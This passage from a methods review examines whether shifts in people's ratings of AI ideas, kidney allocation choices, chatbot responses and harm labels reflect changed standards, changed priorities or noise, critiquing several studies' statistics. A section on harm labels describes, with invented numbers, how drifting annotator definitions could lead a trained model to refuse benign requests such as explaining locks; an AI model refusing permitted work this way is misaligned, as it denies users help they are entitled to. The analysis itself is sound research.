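Each scientist rated the control only once per round. Qin and colleagues point out that with a single rating per occasion, analysts can't separate a change peculiar to one person from random error. So if some scientists' ratings rose while others' fell, and the changes cancelled out in the average, they would have shown up only as poor reliability.

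### Did the scientists' priorities change?

A rise in the control's score would suggest recalibration. To look for reprioritization, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each dimension counted towards overall quality, and whether that weight differed between rounds. In simplified form, their model is

overall quality = baseline + Σ wₖdₖ + round × (shift + Σ vₖdₖ).

Here dₖ is an idea's score on dimension k, and "round" is 0 for the first set of ratings and 1 for the second. The weight of dimension k is wₖ in the first round and wₖ + vₖ in the second, so reprioritization would make some vₖ nonzero. Each participant had a separate baseline to account for people who score everything high or low.

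None of the eight weights changed significantly. The smallest P value was 0.21 after correcting for eight tests. In the 57-person version, effectiveness, clarity and originality had the largest weights, at 0.58, 0.54 and 0.53.

The evidence supports only the claim that the group's average weights did not change enough for this study to detect. This is weaker than Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the structure of the scientists' judgment stayed stable. Opposite changes in individuals' weights could have cancelled out here too. The study could not have estimated each scientist's weights, because seven ideas per round are too few to determine eight weights. Research on moral choices about kidney allocation follows individuals' weights more closely.

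### Tuning on the first round, correcting the second

For each participant, a language model generated 100 candidate ideas by combining the person's recent work, or their adviser's, with a highly cited paper from the same department or a different one. A second language model, the evaluator, scored the candidates on the eight dimensions and added up the scores using weights the researchers chose. The six highest-ranked ideas, three of each kind, went into the first survey.

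Those initial weights could be improved. Originality and departure from established approaches together made up half the total, and clarity only 5%. In the scientists' own ratings, clarity was among the most heavily weighted criteria, and departure from established approaches had no detectable weight.

Zhang and colleagues tuned the evaluator using the first-round ratings from 41 faculty members. They adjusted its score on each dimension to match the human scores, then fitted a regression that predicted overall quality from the adjusted scores. The tuned evaluator ranked the same 100 candidates again, and its top six went into the second survey. Tuning raised the correlation between its scores and the human ratings of the first-round ideas from 0.19 to 0.32, which still accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in those ratings.

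The correlation weakened on the second-round ideas, which the paper attributes to changed standards. Two other explanations are at least as likely. Models usually predict less accurately on ideas they were not fitted to, and the tuned evaluator had ranked all the second-round ideas highly, so there was less difference between them to predict.

On average, the second set of AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first. A developer without a control would probably report this as the benefit of tuning. Zhang and colleagues instead subtracted each person's change on the control, a method called difference-in-differences:

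corrected gain = (AI ideas, round 2 − AI ideas, round 1) − (control, round 2 − control, round 1).

The result was −0.156 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.766 to 0.454. The paper concludes that the apparent gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for drift.

### A gain that is unproven

That conclusion is too strong. The corrected interval contains zero, but it also contains the raw gain of 0.29 and gains 50% larger. The data are consistent with the tuning having no effect, doing some harm, or producing the full raw gain.

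The raw and corrected figures differ only by the control's rise of 0.44 points, so the claim that drift explains the gain can be no more certain than the drift itself, which is not statistically significant. In the earlier version, the corrected gain was −0.333, with an interval that ended at 0.194, below the raw gain of 0.28. Those data did support the claim that the correction shrinks the gain, but this result depended on which participants the researchers excluded.

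Difference-in-differences also assumes parallel trends, and more data would not make that assumption true. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) describes the design as the most widely used in economics for drawing causal conclusions from observational data, and defines parallel trends to mean that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. Here, the assumption holds only if the scientists' standards for AI ideas moved exactly as far as their standard for the control. Economists usually look for evidence of parallel trends in earlier periods, when neither group had received the treatment. A study with two rounds has no earlier period, although a round of ratings before the tuning would have supplied one.

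*What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) explains that the assumption also depends on the scale, because two groups that start at different levels and change by the same number of points change by different percentages. The control scored well above the AI ideas. Suppose a control starts at 6 and the AI ideas at 3, and more lenient scientists raise every score by 10%. The control gains 0.6 points and the AI ideas gain 0.3. Subtracting the control's gain from both would make the AI ideas appear to have got worse. In the 57-person version, Zhang and colleagues found no sign that higher-rated controls had drifted further than lower-rated ones, which is some evidence against proportional drift.

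Familiarity could also violate the assumption. People may like an idea more on a second reading because they understand it better, even if their standards haven't changed. The *COSMIN Risk of Bias tool to assess the quality of studies*, a checklist for health research, requires repeated measurements to be independent of each other, and two ratings of a half-remembered idea may not be. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out familiarity. If it raised the control's score, the correction lowered the new AI ideas' scores too much, because raters had not seen those ideas before.

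The AI ideas that people happened to see twice offer a partial check. The tuned evaluator chose from the same 100 candidates, so an average of 2.78 of its six picks had already appeared in the first round. The new picks scored 0.57 points higher than the ideas they replaced, or 0.12 after the correction. If about half the list improved by 0.57 points and the whole list by only 0.29, ratings of the repeated AI ideas must have barely changed. This calculation is approximate because the overlap may have varied between people. But in a group of 24 people who re-rated all seven ideas, the average rise was also small, at 0.13 points.

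Like the control, the repeated AI ideas are anchor items, and they show little sign of growing leniency or a familiarity effect. Most of the 0.57-point gain remains if the scientists judged the new ideas by the same standard as the repeated AI ideas, but almost none remains if that standard shifted as it seemed to for the control.

Luck may have inflated the 0.57. The evaluator learned from the first-round scores, so ideas that scored low by chance were slightly more likely to be dropped. The ideas that stayed would then tend to score lower the second time. The effect is probably small, because a model with so few parameters can't memorise individual ideas.

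### How large a sharper test would have to be

The published standard error of measurement is enough for a rough answer. The calculation is this reference's own. Assume that every rating has an independent error of 1.585 points, and that each of N people rates six AI ideas and k anchors in each round. Averaging six ratings divides the error variance by 6, and averaging k anchors divides it by k. Each average enters twice, once per round, so the standard error of the corrected gain is

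1.585 × √(2 × (1/6 + 1/k) / N).

With one anchor and 63 people, this gives 0.305, or an interval of ±0.61, which matches the published interval. Without the correction, the same calculation gives ±0.23, so subtracting a single noisy control made the interval more than two and a half times as wide.

The table's last column shows the number of people, rounded up to the next ten, needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.29 points.

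| Anchors per person | Interval with 63 people | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.61 | 550 |
| 3 | ±0.40 | 240 |
| 6 | ±0.33 | 160 |

Adding anchors takes much less effort than recruiting several hundred more scientists, but it would lengthen the survey, which took 20 to 30 minutes with seven ideas and would take perhaps 35 to 50 with twelve. Several anchors of differing quality would also show whether drift depends on how good an idea is, which one control per person cannot show.

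A developer who only wants to know whether tuning helped could avoid the correction. In the second round, each scientist would rate six ideas chosen by the tuned evaluator and six chosen by the original one, in random order and without labels. Each scientist would judge both sets by the same standard on the same day, so drift between rounds would cancel out. On the same assumptions, about 80 scientists would be enough, although differences in quality between individual ideas would raise that number. The two sets should not share ideas, and none should have appeared in the first round, or familiarity would favour one set.

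## Changed values or noise in kidney allocation choices

Seven ideas per round were too few to show whether any one scientist's priorities had changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) collected 60 choices from each person in each session, enough to estimate roughly how much each consideration matters to that person. Repeating the session a few days later shows whether the estimate changes.

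Laypeople saw pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which patient should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient: dependent children, years on the waiting list, years of life the transplant would add, the chance of rejecting the organ, expected weekly hours of work, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, and obesity. Participants could complete up to five sessions, each about 22 minutes long and about two days apart. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only those 404. The 132 who completed all five took a little over eight days on average.

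Every question was a comparison, so if a participant reverses a choice and sticks with the new one, the cause is reprioritization or reconceptualization, not a stricter or more lenient standard. If the participant keeps switching, noise is the simpler explanation.

### Six cases that came back

Keswani and colleagues repeated six of the pairs twice in every session. They shuffled the facts and the patients' positions each time to make people less likely to recognise the repeats. Two of the pairs were easy. In one, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B only 10, but the other seven facts all favoured B. In the two hardest pairs, four facts favoured each patient.

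For each pair, the researchers calculated

response stability = times the person gave their usual answer ÷ times they saw the pair.

Someone who sees a pair ten times and picks patient A in eight of them has a response stability of 0.8, or an instability of 20%. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the six pairs and was lowest for the two easy ones. A person who tossed a coin every time would have an average instability of about 38% over ten showings, rather than 50%, because whichever patient came up more often would count as the usual answer. Even on the hard pairs, then, participants were on average much more consistent than if they had been guessing.

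An instability of 20% is still high for a developer who collects each label once, because two answers picked at random from a person with that instability would differ about a third of the time. Judgments of chatbot answers can be just as unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of stored responses after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Verdicts of "slightly better" changed so often that the researchers tested their models only on pairs that a rater had called "much better".

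Keswani and colleagues also looked for factors associated with instability, as *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) had done with fewer than 50 people. They found that answers were less stable when the person's own weights gave the two patients similar scores, when the person took more facts into account, and when they took longer to decide. They conclude that instability isn't just random noise.

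The link with difficulty doesn't support that conclusion, because the Bradley–Terry formula predicts it even for a person whose values never change. If one patient leads by 2 points on their scale, they will pick the other patient 12% of the time. If the lead is only half a point, this rises to 38%. The link with slow answers is some evidence against careless clicking, but a person can hesitate between two patients for a long time without changing their values.

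Response stability also does not depend on the order of the answers. Suppose one participant picks A at both showings in each of the first three sessions and B at both showings in each of the last two. Another picks A once and B once in each of the first four sessions, and A twice in the fifth. Both have chosen A six times out of ten, so both have a stability of 0.6, although the first seems to have changed their mind and the second seems to have been undecided throughout.

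The double showings could distinguish these two people. Noise should make answers disagree as often within a session as between sessions, whereas a change of values should produce more disagreement between sessions. Response stability combines the two kinds of disagreement. A fair test would also have to allow for memory, since someone who recognises a pair after ten minutes may repeat their earlier answer.

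### Comparing one session's model with another's

The second measure, model stability, uses all 60 choices. The researchers fitted a logistic model to each person's answers in each session, which amounts to estimating the eight weights in the Bradley–Terry formula. They then had the models from two sessions choose between the patients in 10,000 random pairs and counted how often the models agreed. Some agreement happens by chance, so they corrected for it:

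model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, model stability is (0.85 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.7. Identical models score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

Even a person with fixed values would score below 1, because 60 noisy choices can't pin down eight weights exactly. The useful evidence is how agreement changes with the time between sessions. Suppose a person's true weight on waiting time is w₁ in one session and w₂ in another, and the estimates contain independent errors e₁ and e₂. The two estimates then differ by

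(w₂ − w₁) + (e₂ − e₁).

If values are fixed, the first bracket is zero. The second bracket has variance 2σ² whether the sessions are two days apart or eight, so random error lowers agreement by the same amount at every gap. If the true weight takes a random step of variance τ² between consecutive sessions, the two brackets together have variance 2σ² + kτ² for sessions k steps apart. Agreement then falls as the gap grows, so a decline suggests reprioritization.

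Keswani and colleagues found that model stability declined slightly as the time between sessions increased. The correlation was −0.12, so the time between sessions explains only about 1% of the variation in the rankings. The correlation was statistically significant (P < 0.001), but each person contributed up to ten pairs of sessions, and treating those pairs as independent would exaggerate the significance.

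An unusual first session could also produce the decline, since people who are still learning the task may answer its 60 questions more erratically. For someone who attends all five sessions, only one of the four pairs of neighbouring sessions includes the first, but the pair furthest apart always does. Erratic answers in the first session would therefore make agreement fall as the gap grows, even if values stayed fixed from the second session on. Carelessness that grew evenly from session to session is a less likely explanation, because pairs with short and long gaps have the same average mix of early and late sessions. Repeating the analysis without the first session would help show whether that session caused the decline.

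### Fewer facts, and models that went out of date

The researchers divided the 404 people at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | How their use of the facts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more on their most important fact |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, from a more even spread of weights |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many facts throughout |
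| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most facts, with the largest changes in weights |

The last column relies on entropy, which measures how evenly a person spreads weight over the facts. If pₖ is the share of weight on fact k, entropy is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. It is 0 for someone who decides on one fact alone, 0.69 for someone who uses two equally, and 2.08 for someone who uses all eight equally. Entropy fell over the sessions in the first two groups, with correlations of −0.23 and −0.19, and the most important fact gained influence. This is reprioritization if people came to care less about the other facts. But entropy would also fall if they only answered more consistently, because noise gives irrelevant facts some weight in the fitted model.

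The evidence of change in the last group is weaker than it seems. The researchers kept a running total of the squared changes in each person's weights from session to session, and this total had a correlation of 0.74 with session number. Such a total cannot fall, so random error alone would produce a strong correlation.

Keswani and colleagues then tested how well AI models could predict the choices. They trained two kinds of small neural network on each person's own answers, and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's answers. For the network built on the Bradley–Terry formula, error was 16 percentage points higher in the group that was unstable on both measures than in the group that was stable on both. For GPT-2, the gap was 5 points. Some of this gap between groups was inevitable, since erratic answers are hard to predict whatever causes them. GPT-2 did worse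 than the individual networks in every group.

A better sign of changing values would be error that grows with time. To test for this, the researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on the sessions that followed. In the least stable group, error rose significantly with time when the network was trained on the first, third or fourth session, but not quite significantly when it was trained on the second (P = 0.06). If the logarithms in their regression are natural, the fitted error for this group rises from about 24% to 31% over the 240 comparisons after the first session, while the most stable group's rises from 14% to 17%. The most stable group's error didn't rise detectably when the network was trained on the fourth session.

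If people answered more carelessly as the study went on, their later choices would be harder to predict, just as they would be if their values had changed. Training a model on the fifth session and predicting the earlier ones could separate the two explanations. The error would grow for sessions further back if values had changed, but shrink if people had become more careless, because their earliest answers would be the least noisy.

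### When there may be no opinion to measure

Both explanations assume that the person had values to begin with, but some answers are non-attitudes, given by people who have no opinion on the question. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study in which Converse found that, on some political issues, people asked the same question months apart seemed to answer almost at random.

A constructed preference is an in-between case. The person forms a judgment on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so a different wording or mood can produce a different answer. For example, people respond differently to the same treatment depending on whether it is described as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. Few laypeople have had to weigh one stranger's children against another's years of waiting, so many of the kidney choices were probably constructed this way. Ghafouri and colleagues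 accept that such answers can carry information. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it.

Researchers looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses from 1 to 100. In 44 cases, one person rated the same response to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. For example, someone rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Of the other five, four looked like mistakes, such as a high score for a chatbot that had only repeated the user's words, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

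Nobody asked the raters, so these labels depend on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. The cases also can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

The 44 cases are also poor evidence of change over time. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRISM-X* that after the opening turn of each conversation, PRISM participants rated two responses sampled from the same model. Two replies to "thank you" can easily be identical, so some of the 44 cases may be identical answers that a person rated side by side. Such cases would show how loosely people use a 100-point slider, but not that anyone's standard changed.

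For the second dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI to comply with each of 150 requests. Everyone rated each request only once, in a task that took a median of 65 minutes. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

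For their best-known result, they used a broader measure. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person

inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within a theme ÷ expected variance in random sets of that person's ratings.

A ratio well below 1 means that a person rates requests on the same theme alike. The half of the raters with lower ratios gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five raters and took the majority verdict on whether each request was harmful. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the verdict for 18.6% of requests. In their appendix, however, panels from the consistent half reversed 17 of the full pool's 150 verdicts (11%), and panels from the inconsistent half reversed 11 (7%). The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two.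 Removing a random half of the raters would probably also flip some close verdicts, so the effect of inconsistency itself may be even smaller than 11%.

The ratio can also penalise good judgment. Li and colleagues deliberately included requests at every level of harm. For example, they turned one seed request about illegal guns into a series that ran from how background checks work to how to smuggle weapons. A careful rater would score those two very differently, which raises the variance within the theme. A rater who reacted only to the topic would score both high and look consistent. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters were harsher.

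The ratio therefore describes how someone's ratings varied across different requests during about an hour. Whether it is high or low, the person could rate the same requests identically or quite differently a year later, and finding out would require repeating those requests.

### How little a short history reveals

A developer without repeats might try the kidney study's method and compare each rater's estimated weights early and late. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, show that this can work very badly with ordinary feedback. They used 29,347 PRISM ratings to estimate how much each of 1,396 people rewarded 12 features of a response, such as length, use of lists and relevance to the prompt. They then split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights separately. The correlation between the halves averaged only 0.021.

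These people did have some stable tastes. A statistical model of the whole group showed lasting differences between people for several features, most clearly for length. When Chen and colleagues simulated people with stable differences of that size, the correlations between the two halves were still only 0.006 to 0.044. The typical participant had held six conversations, too few to recover the weights. A developer who compared such a person's first three conversations with their last three would see a large change in priorities even though the person's priorities had stayed the same.

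The kidney study was better placed to distinguish changed values from noise, with 60 choices per session, eight known facts and randomly generated patients. Its estimates of individual weights still contain error, which may have put some people in its unstable groups.

Short histories also limit what a developer gains by modelling people individually. A model with the same weights for everyone ordered 65.8% of PRISM response pairs correctly. Adding the information Chen and colleagues had about each person raised this by at most 0.13 percentage points, while switching to a better model of the whole group raised it by 1.11.

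### Which judgment should the AI follow?

Suppose a participant gives priority to patients with children in the first session and to patients who have waited longest in the last. An AI could learn the first judgment, the last, an average, or something else, and there is a good argument for each option. Keswani and colleagues say the choice depends on why the judgment changed.

The earlier judgment is the better guide to the person's values if they considered everything at first and then started taking shortcuts. Keswani and colleagues suggest that mental fatigue may explain why some participants came to use fewer facts. In that case, a model trained on the last session would copy the shortcut and ignore facts about patients that the person would have wanted to count. An AI system that the person started using later also can't have influenced the earlier judgment. But that judgment may be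 little more than a first impression from somebody who had never thought about kidney allocation.

That weakness is the main reason to prefer the later judgment. Keswani and colleagues cite research suggesting that people work out what they want partly by choosing, and may start with a complicated rule and simplify it as they learn which considerations matter to them. By the end of the fifth session, a participant had made 300 choices, and a model that held them to their earliest answers would ignore everything they had learned since. Some training methods give recent choices more weight for this reason. But later answers aren't necessarily better considered. Participants may be most tired at the end, and they may answer differently again next month.

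If the changes are noise, averaging the two sessions is better than using either alone. Suppose someone whose values are fixed picks the patient they really favour 80% of the time. The majority of five independent answers would be right about 94% of the time. In models like these, which add up weighted facts, the weights from two sessions can also be averaged. If the earlier and later weights favour the same patient, their average always does too, so averaging matters only when they disagree.

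Averaging misrepresents someone who has really changed their mind. A participant may at first give patients lower priority for past crimes and later decide that a criminal record should not affect medical care. The average would still apply half the original penalty, a policy the participant never held and now thinks is unjust.

The remaining option is to show the person both answers and ask which one they stand by. This is the strongest option in principle, because it distinguishes a slip from a considered change and leaves that decision to the person whose values are in question. Keswani and colleagues add that people would have more reason to trust a system that follows the preference they regard as right.

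Endorsement is also a judgment, and people can get it wrong. Two years after the original study, Kirk and colleagues showed 530 PRISM participants the short statements they had written about how an AI should behave. Daily chatbot use among them had risen from 5% to 32%, yet 92.0% agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences. When given the chance to edit it, 46.8% did, mostly making small changes. The values in these statements may well have been stable, but people may also find it easy to agree with a general statement in their own words.

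People's general statements are also weak evidence about their particular choices. Chen and colleagues found that in the PRISM ratings, people's rankings of broad qualities such as factuality didn't predict how much they rewarded length, but their requests for shorter or longer answers did. Someone who wants to know which kidney decision a participant endorses should therefore ask about the two patients, or whether a criminal record should count, rather than about fairness in general.

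Endorsement seems the best guide when the cases matter and a developer can practically ask for it. For other cases, averaging is a sensible default while repeated answers go back and forth, but the later judgment should be used instead once a change has lasted through several sessions and appears across many cases. The earlier judgment should be preferred only when there is positive evidence that the later answers were worse.

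### Telling reflection from fatigue

An expert can't check whether being a child should count for more than years of waiting for a kidney, the way they could check a chatbot's explanation of compound interest. Evidence of changed values or noise therefore has to come from how the person reached the judgment. The table lists some tests and the results to expect in each case.

| Test | If the person reconsidered | If the person was tired |
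|---|---|---|
| Compare the end of one session with the start of the next | The new priorities persist | The old priorities return after a rest |
| Repeat a pair within a late session | The two answers usually agree | They disagree more than in early sessions |
| Give some people shorter sessions, chosen at random | The change is about as large | The change is smaller |
| Draw attention to a fact the person has stopped using | The choice stays the same | The choice often goes back |
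| Show both answers without their dates | The person defends the later one | The person prefers the earlier one |

The kidney study offers a little evidence that reflection, or at least practice, explains why some participants continued to use fewer facts from one session to the next. They had about two days between sessions, so ordinary tiredness should have worn off. Boredom with the study as a whole is still a possible explanation, since it might have lasted through the break.

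People who completed all five sessions also rated how much each fact had influenced them. The groups with stable answers used the fewest facts but still described several others as important, so they showed the largest gap between their stated reasons and their choices. They may have stopped attending to facts they would want to count, which would favour the earlier judgment. Alternatively, they may have overstated how many facts they considered. The difference between the groups was only borderline significant (P = 0.05), and it disappeared when participants ranked the facts instead of scoring them.

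Some people will look at both answers and be unable to say which they prefer. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing more cases to someone whose preferences are still forming, and pointing out the inconsistencies to someone who simply finds the cases hard. If neither helps, a developer shouldn't use the person's last answer as a training label as though it expressed a value. Recording that the person has no settled preference would be more accurate and would leave the decision to an openly chosen rule, such as giving the kidney to whoever has waited longer.

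## Annotators who redefine the category while labelling

Participants in the kidney study could change how much each of eight facts counted, but the researchers had fixed the list. Annotators who decide whether an output is "harmful" or "good" have more freedom, because no written definition covers every case and they have to fill the gaps themselves. Over time, they may use the same name for a different category. This can happen because the mix of examples changes, labelling helps annotators work out what they want, or the developer rewrites the definition.

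### Rarer examples and wider categories

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed Harvard students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The colours ran from very purple to very blue, and half of the first 200 dots came from the blue side. That share then fell in steps to 6% for one group and stayed at 50% for the other. The group whose share stayed at 50% judged the colours the same way at the end as at the start. The group that saw fewer blue dots began to call dots blue that they would have rejected earlier. Almost all of the change was in the middle of the spectrum.

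Six more studies varied the design.

| Study | People analysed | What the researchers did | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Cut blue dots from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| 2 | 39 | Announced the cut in advance | Widened |
| 3 | 91 | Asked some people to stay consistent, and offered some of them money for it | Widened |
| 4 | 37 | Made the cut all at once for some people | Widened |
| 5 | 22 | Raised blue dots from 6% to 50% | Narrowed |
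| 6 | 48 | Cut threatening faces from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| 7 | 84 | Cut unethical research proposals from 33% to 4% | Widened |

The samples are small, but each person made hundreds of judgments, and the reversal in the fifth study is hard to explain by tiredness or practice. The chance to win money may have reduced the shift a little. In the third study, compared with students given no special instructions, the estimated shift was about 30% smaller among students who could win $10 for consistency and about 27% larger among those who were only asked to be consistent.

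The last study most closely resembles annotation. Students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals, which an earlier group of online participants had rated for acceptability. Once clearly unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching.

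The dots differ in only one respect, so in the first section's rating model a wider category of blue is just a lower threshold. The dot result is therefore recalibration, although the paper calls it concept change. But harm has many aspects, and an annotator who used to reject only dangerous instructions and now also rejects sarcasm has added a feature to the sum. A shortage of clear cases could therefore lead to reconceptualization too.

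### Range-frequency theory and how to remove the shift

Parducci's range-frequency theory offers an explanation. It holds that people judge an item partly by its position between the lowest and highest values they have seen, and partly by its rank among those values. With w as the weight on the first part,

judgment = w × position in the range + (1 − w) × rank.

As an invented example, suppose colours run from 0 (most purple) to 100 (most blue). A person's judgment of a dot gives a weight of w = 0.8 to its position on this scale and 0.2 to the percentage of other dots it is bluer than. The person says "blue" when the judgment exceeds 50. At first the dots are spread evenly, so a dot at 45 is bluer than 45% of the others. The judgment is 45, and the person says "not blue". Later, 94% of dots come from the purple half. The same dot is now bluer than about 85% of the others, so the judgment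 rises to 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 85 = 53, and the person says "blue". The boundary has moved from 50 to about 43, although the person's rule has not changed.

The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to widen the range of the rare category. If the few remaining blue dots extended to 128 on the same scale, the dot at 45 would be 35% of the way up the range, and the judgment would return to 45. Levari tested this idea in 2022. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, report that widening the range reduced or eliminated the shift.

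*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* replicated the colour shift in two experiments and found that a rival account, criterion-setting theory, could predict it too. Albrecht and Spektor also point to studies in which the shift appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's. A theory based only on range and rank would not predict that difference, so people's existing beliefs about a category may affect how readily they expand it.

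Feedback matters even more. Levari's participants never learned whether their answers were right. In visual search, such as looking for a weapon in a suitcase, rarity usually has the opposite effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which making targets rare raised the share that people missed from 10% to 30–40%. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tried to reconcile the two findings and, according to Caruso and colleagues, found that the category widened when people got no feedback and narrowed when they did. One explanation is that a long run of confirmed "no" answers makes people reluctant to say "yes".

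The widening also occurs less consistently in realistic tasks. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested experts and novices who looked for cancerous blood cells. When such cells were rare, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell cancerous if they received feedback, but neither group's threshold moved significantly without it. A study of road hazards had a similar result.

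### Harm labels on a safer model

Safety annotators may face the same conditions as Levari's students. Clear violations become rare as a developer improves a model, and annotators seldom learn the right answer for an ordinary item. The table uses invented numbers to show what could happen to 1,000 outputs. Annotators call every clear violation and some of the borderline outputs harmful.

| | Clear violations | Borderline outputs | Borderline outputs called harmful | All outputs called harmful |
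|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 200 | 200 | 20% | 240 |
| December, same definition | 20 | 200 | 20% | 60 |
| December, wider definition | 20 | 200 | 50% | 120 |

Harmful outputs fell by three-quarters under January's definition, but the developer sees a drop of only half. Borderline outputs received 40 of the 240 harmful labels in January and 100 of the 120 in December. A model trained on December's labels would learn mostly to avoid borderline material, and might start refusing to explain how a lock works.

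This application is an inference, because no published study seems to have varied how common violations are and measured how safety annotators respond. The blood-cell results suggest that trained people with a well-defined target may not shift at all. But "harmful" is a looser category than "cancerous", and closer to what people judged in the ethics proposals.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) provides indirect evidence from a survey in which people rated the toxicity of online comments. Participants who had witnessed toxic content online had 0.78 times the odds of rating a new comment toxic, which would lower a 50% chance to 44%. Those who had been targets of it had 1.48 times the odds, which would raise a 50% chance to 60%. The lower odds among witnesses fit the idea that people judge a comment against the worst they have seen. But this is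 a correlation, and participants answered the questions about their experience after labelling, so the comments may have influenced what they counted as toxic in their own past.

Widening a category is sometimes reasonable. Levari and colleagues observe that a shopper should accept speckled bananas when yellow ones run out, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. Likewise, a developer choosing which faults to fix next can reasonably let annotators turn to milder ones, but a developer who publishes a yearly rate of harmful outputs needs the definition of "harmful" to stay the same.

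### Criteria that take shape during grading

Even when the mix of examples stays constant, people may not know what they are looking for until they have seen some. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call the resulting change in people's standards criteria drift. They observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria, the user marks some outputs good or bad, and the tool picks the checks that best match those marks.

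Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried it for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. The model's task was to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade some outputs to find out what their criteria were. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

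Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion after meeting a new kind of bad output, which is reconceptualization. Five also reinterpreted an existing criterion. For example, two participants first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entities were. This is closer to recalibration, because the criterion stayed the same and the pass mark dropped. Consistent labels can hide a change like this. One of the two mentioned twice that they had given a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to match their earlier grades.

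Participants also interpreted the same criterion differently. Everyone had a criterion against hashtags, but one participant took it to mean that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, and another that it should list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag character and matched only the second participant's grades.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting them to the model's outputs. The study can't show this because it was short and few participants went through the process more than once. Someone who changes their mind about proper nouns in the first half-hour may well have a fixed view by the second day. Developers deciding what they want are also freer to change criteria than annotators applying someone else's. The finding applies most directly to the start of a project,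 when the people writing the guidelines are still looking at their first outputs.

*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) uses the term concept evolution for changes in a person's idea of the category they are labelling, such as spam or travel-related web pages. The slides *better machine learning through data* describe a test in which nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of pages the same label both times, so about 37 labels changed per person. For six of the nine, the changes leaned significantly in one direction, which random inconsistency would not produce.

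Kulesza and colleagues responded with structured labelling, which lets people sort items into groups and tag them as they label. Suppose someone labelling pictures of cats puts cartoon cats in their own group. If they later decide that cartoons don't count, they can relabel the whole group at once instead of leaving the early cartoons labelled one way and the late ones another. In a controlled study, people labelled more consistently with these tools than without them, and Amershi (2016) adds that participants also preferred the tools. The concept can still change during labelling, but the groups make the change visible and easy to apply to old labels.

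It is hard to confirm in a small project that an annotator has redefined a category. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studied contrasting phrases in research papers, which two annotators could label "annoying". They labelled two batches on different days, with 80 hidden repeats. One annotator kept 61 of the 80 labels and the second kept 67. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on comparable items rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, but was flat within each batch. That looks more like a switch to a looser definition between batches than gradual drift.

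The repeats could hardly show whether the definition of "annoying" had loosened. Even if every repeat had spanned the two batches, a rise of 4.4 percentage points would produce only about three or four extra changes to "annoying" among 80 items. The second annotator made two such changes and none in the other direction, which fits a looser definition but could easily be chance. When a category is rare, a random set of repeats contains few items that could reveal a change in its definition.

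### Definitions changed by the developer

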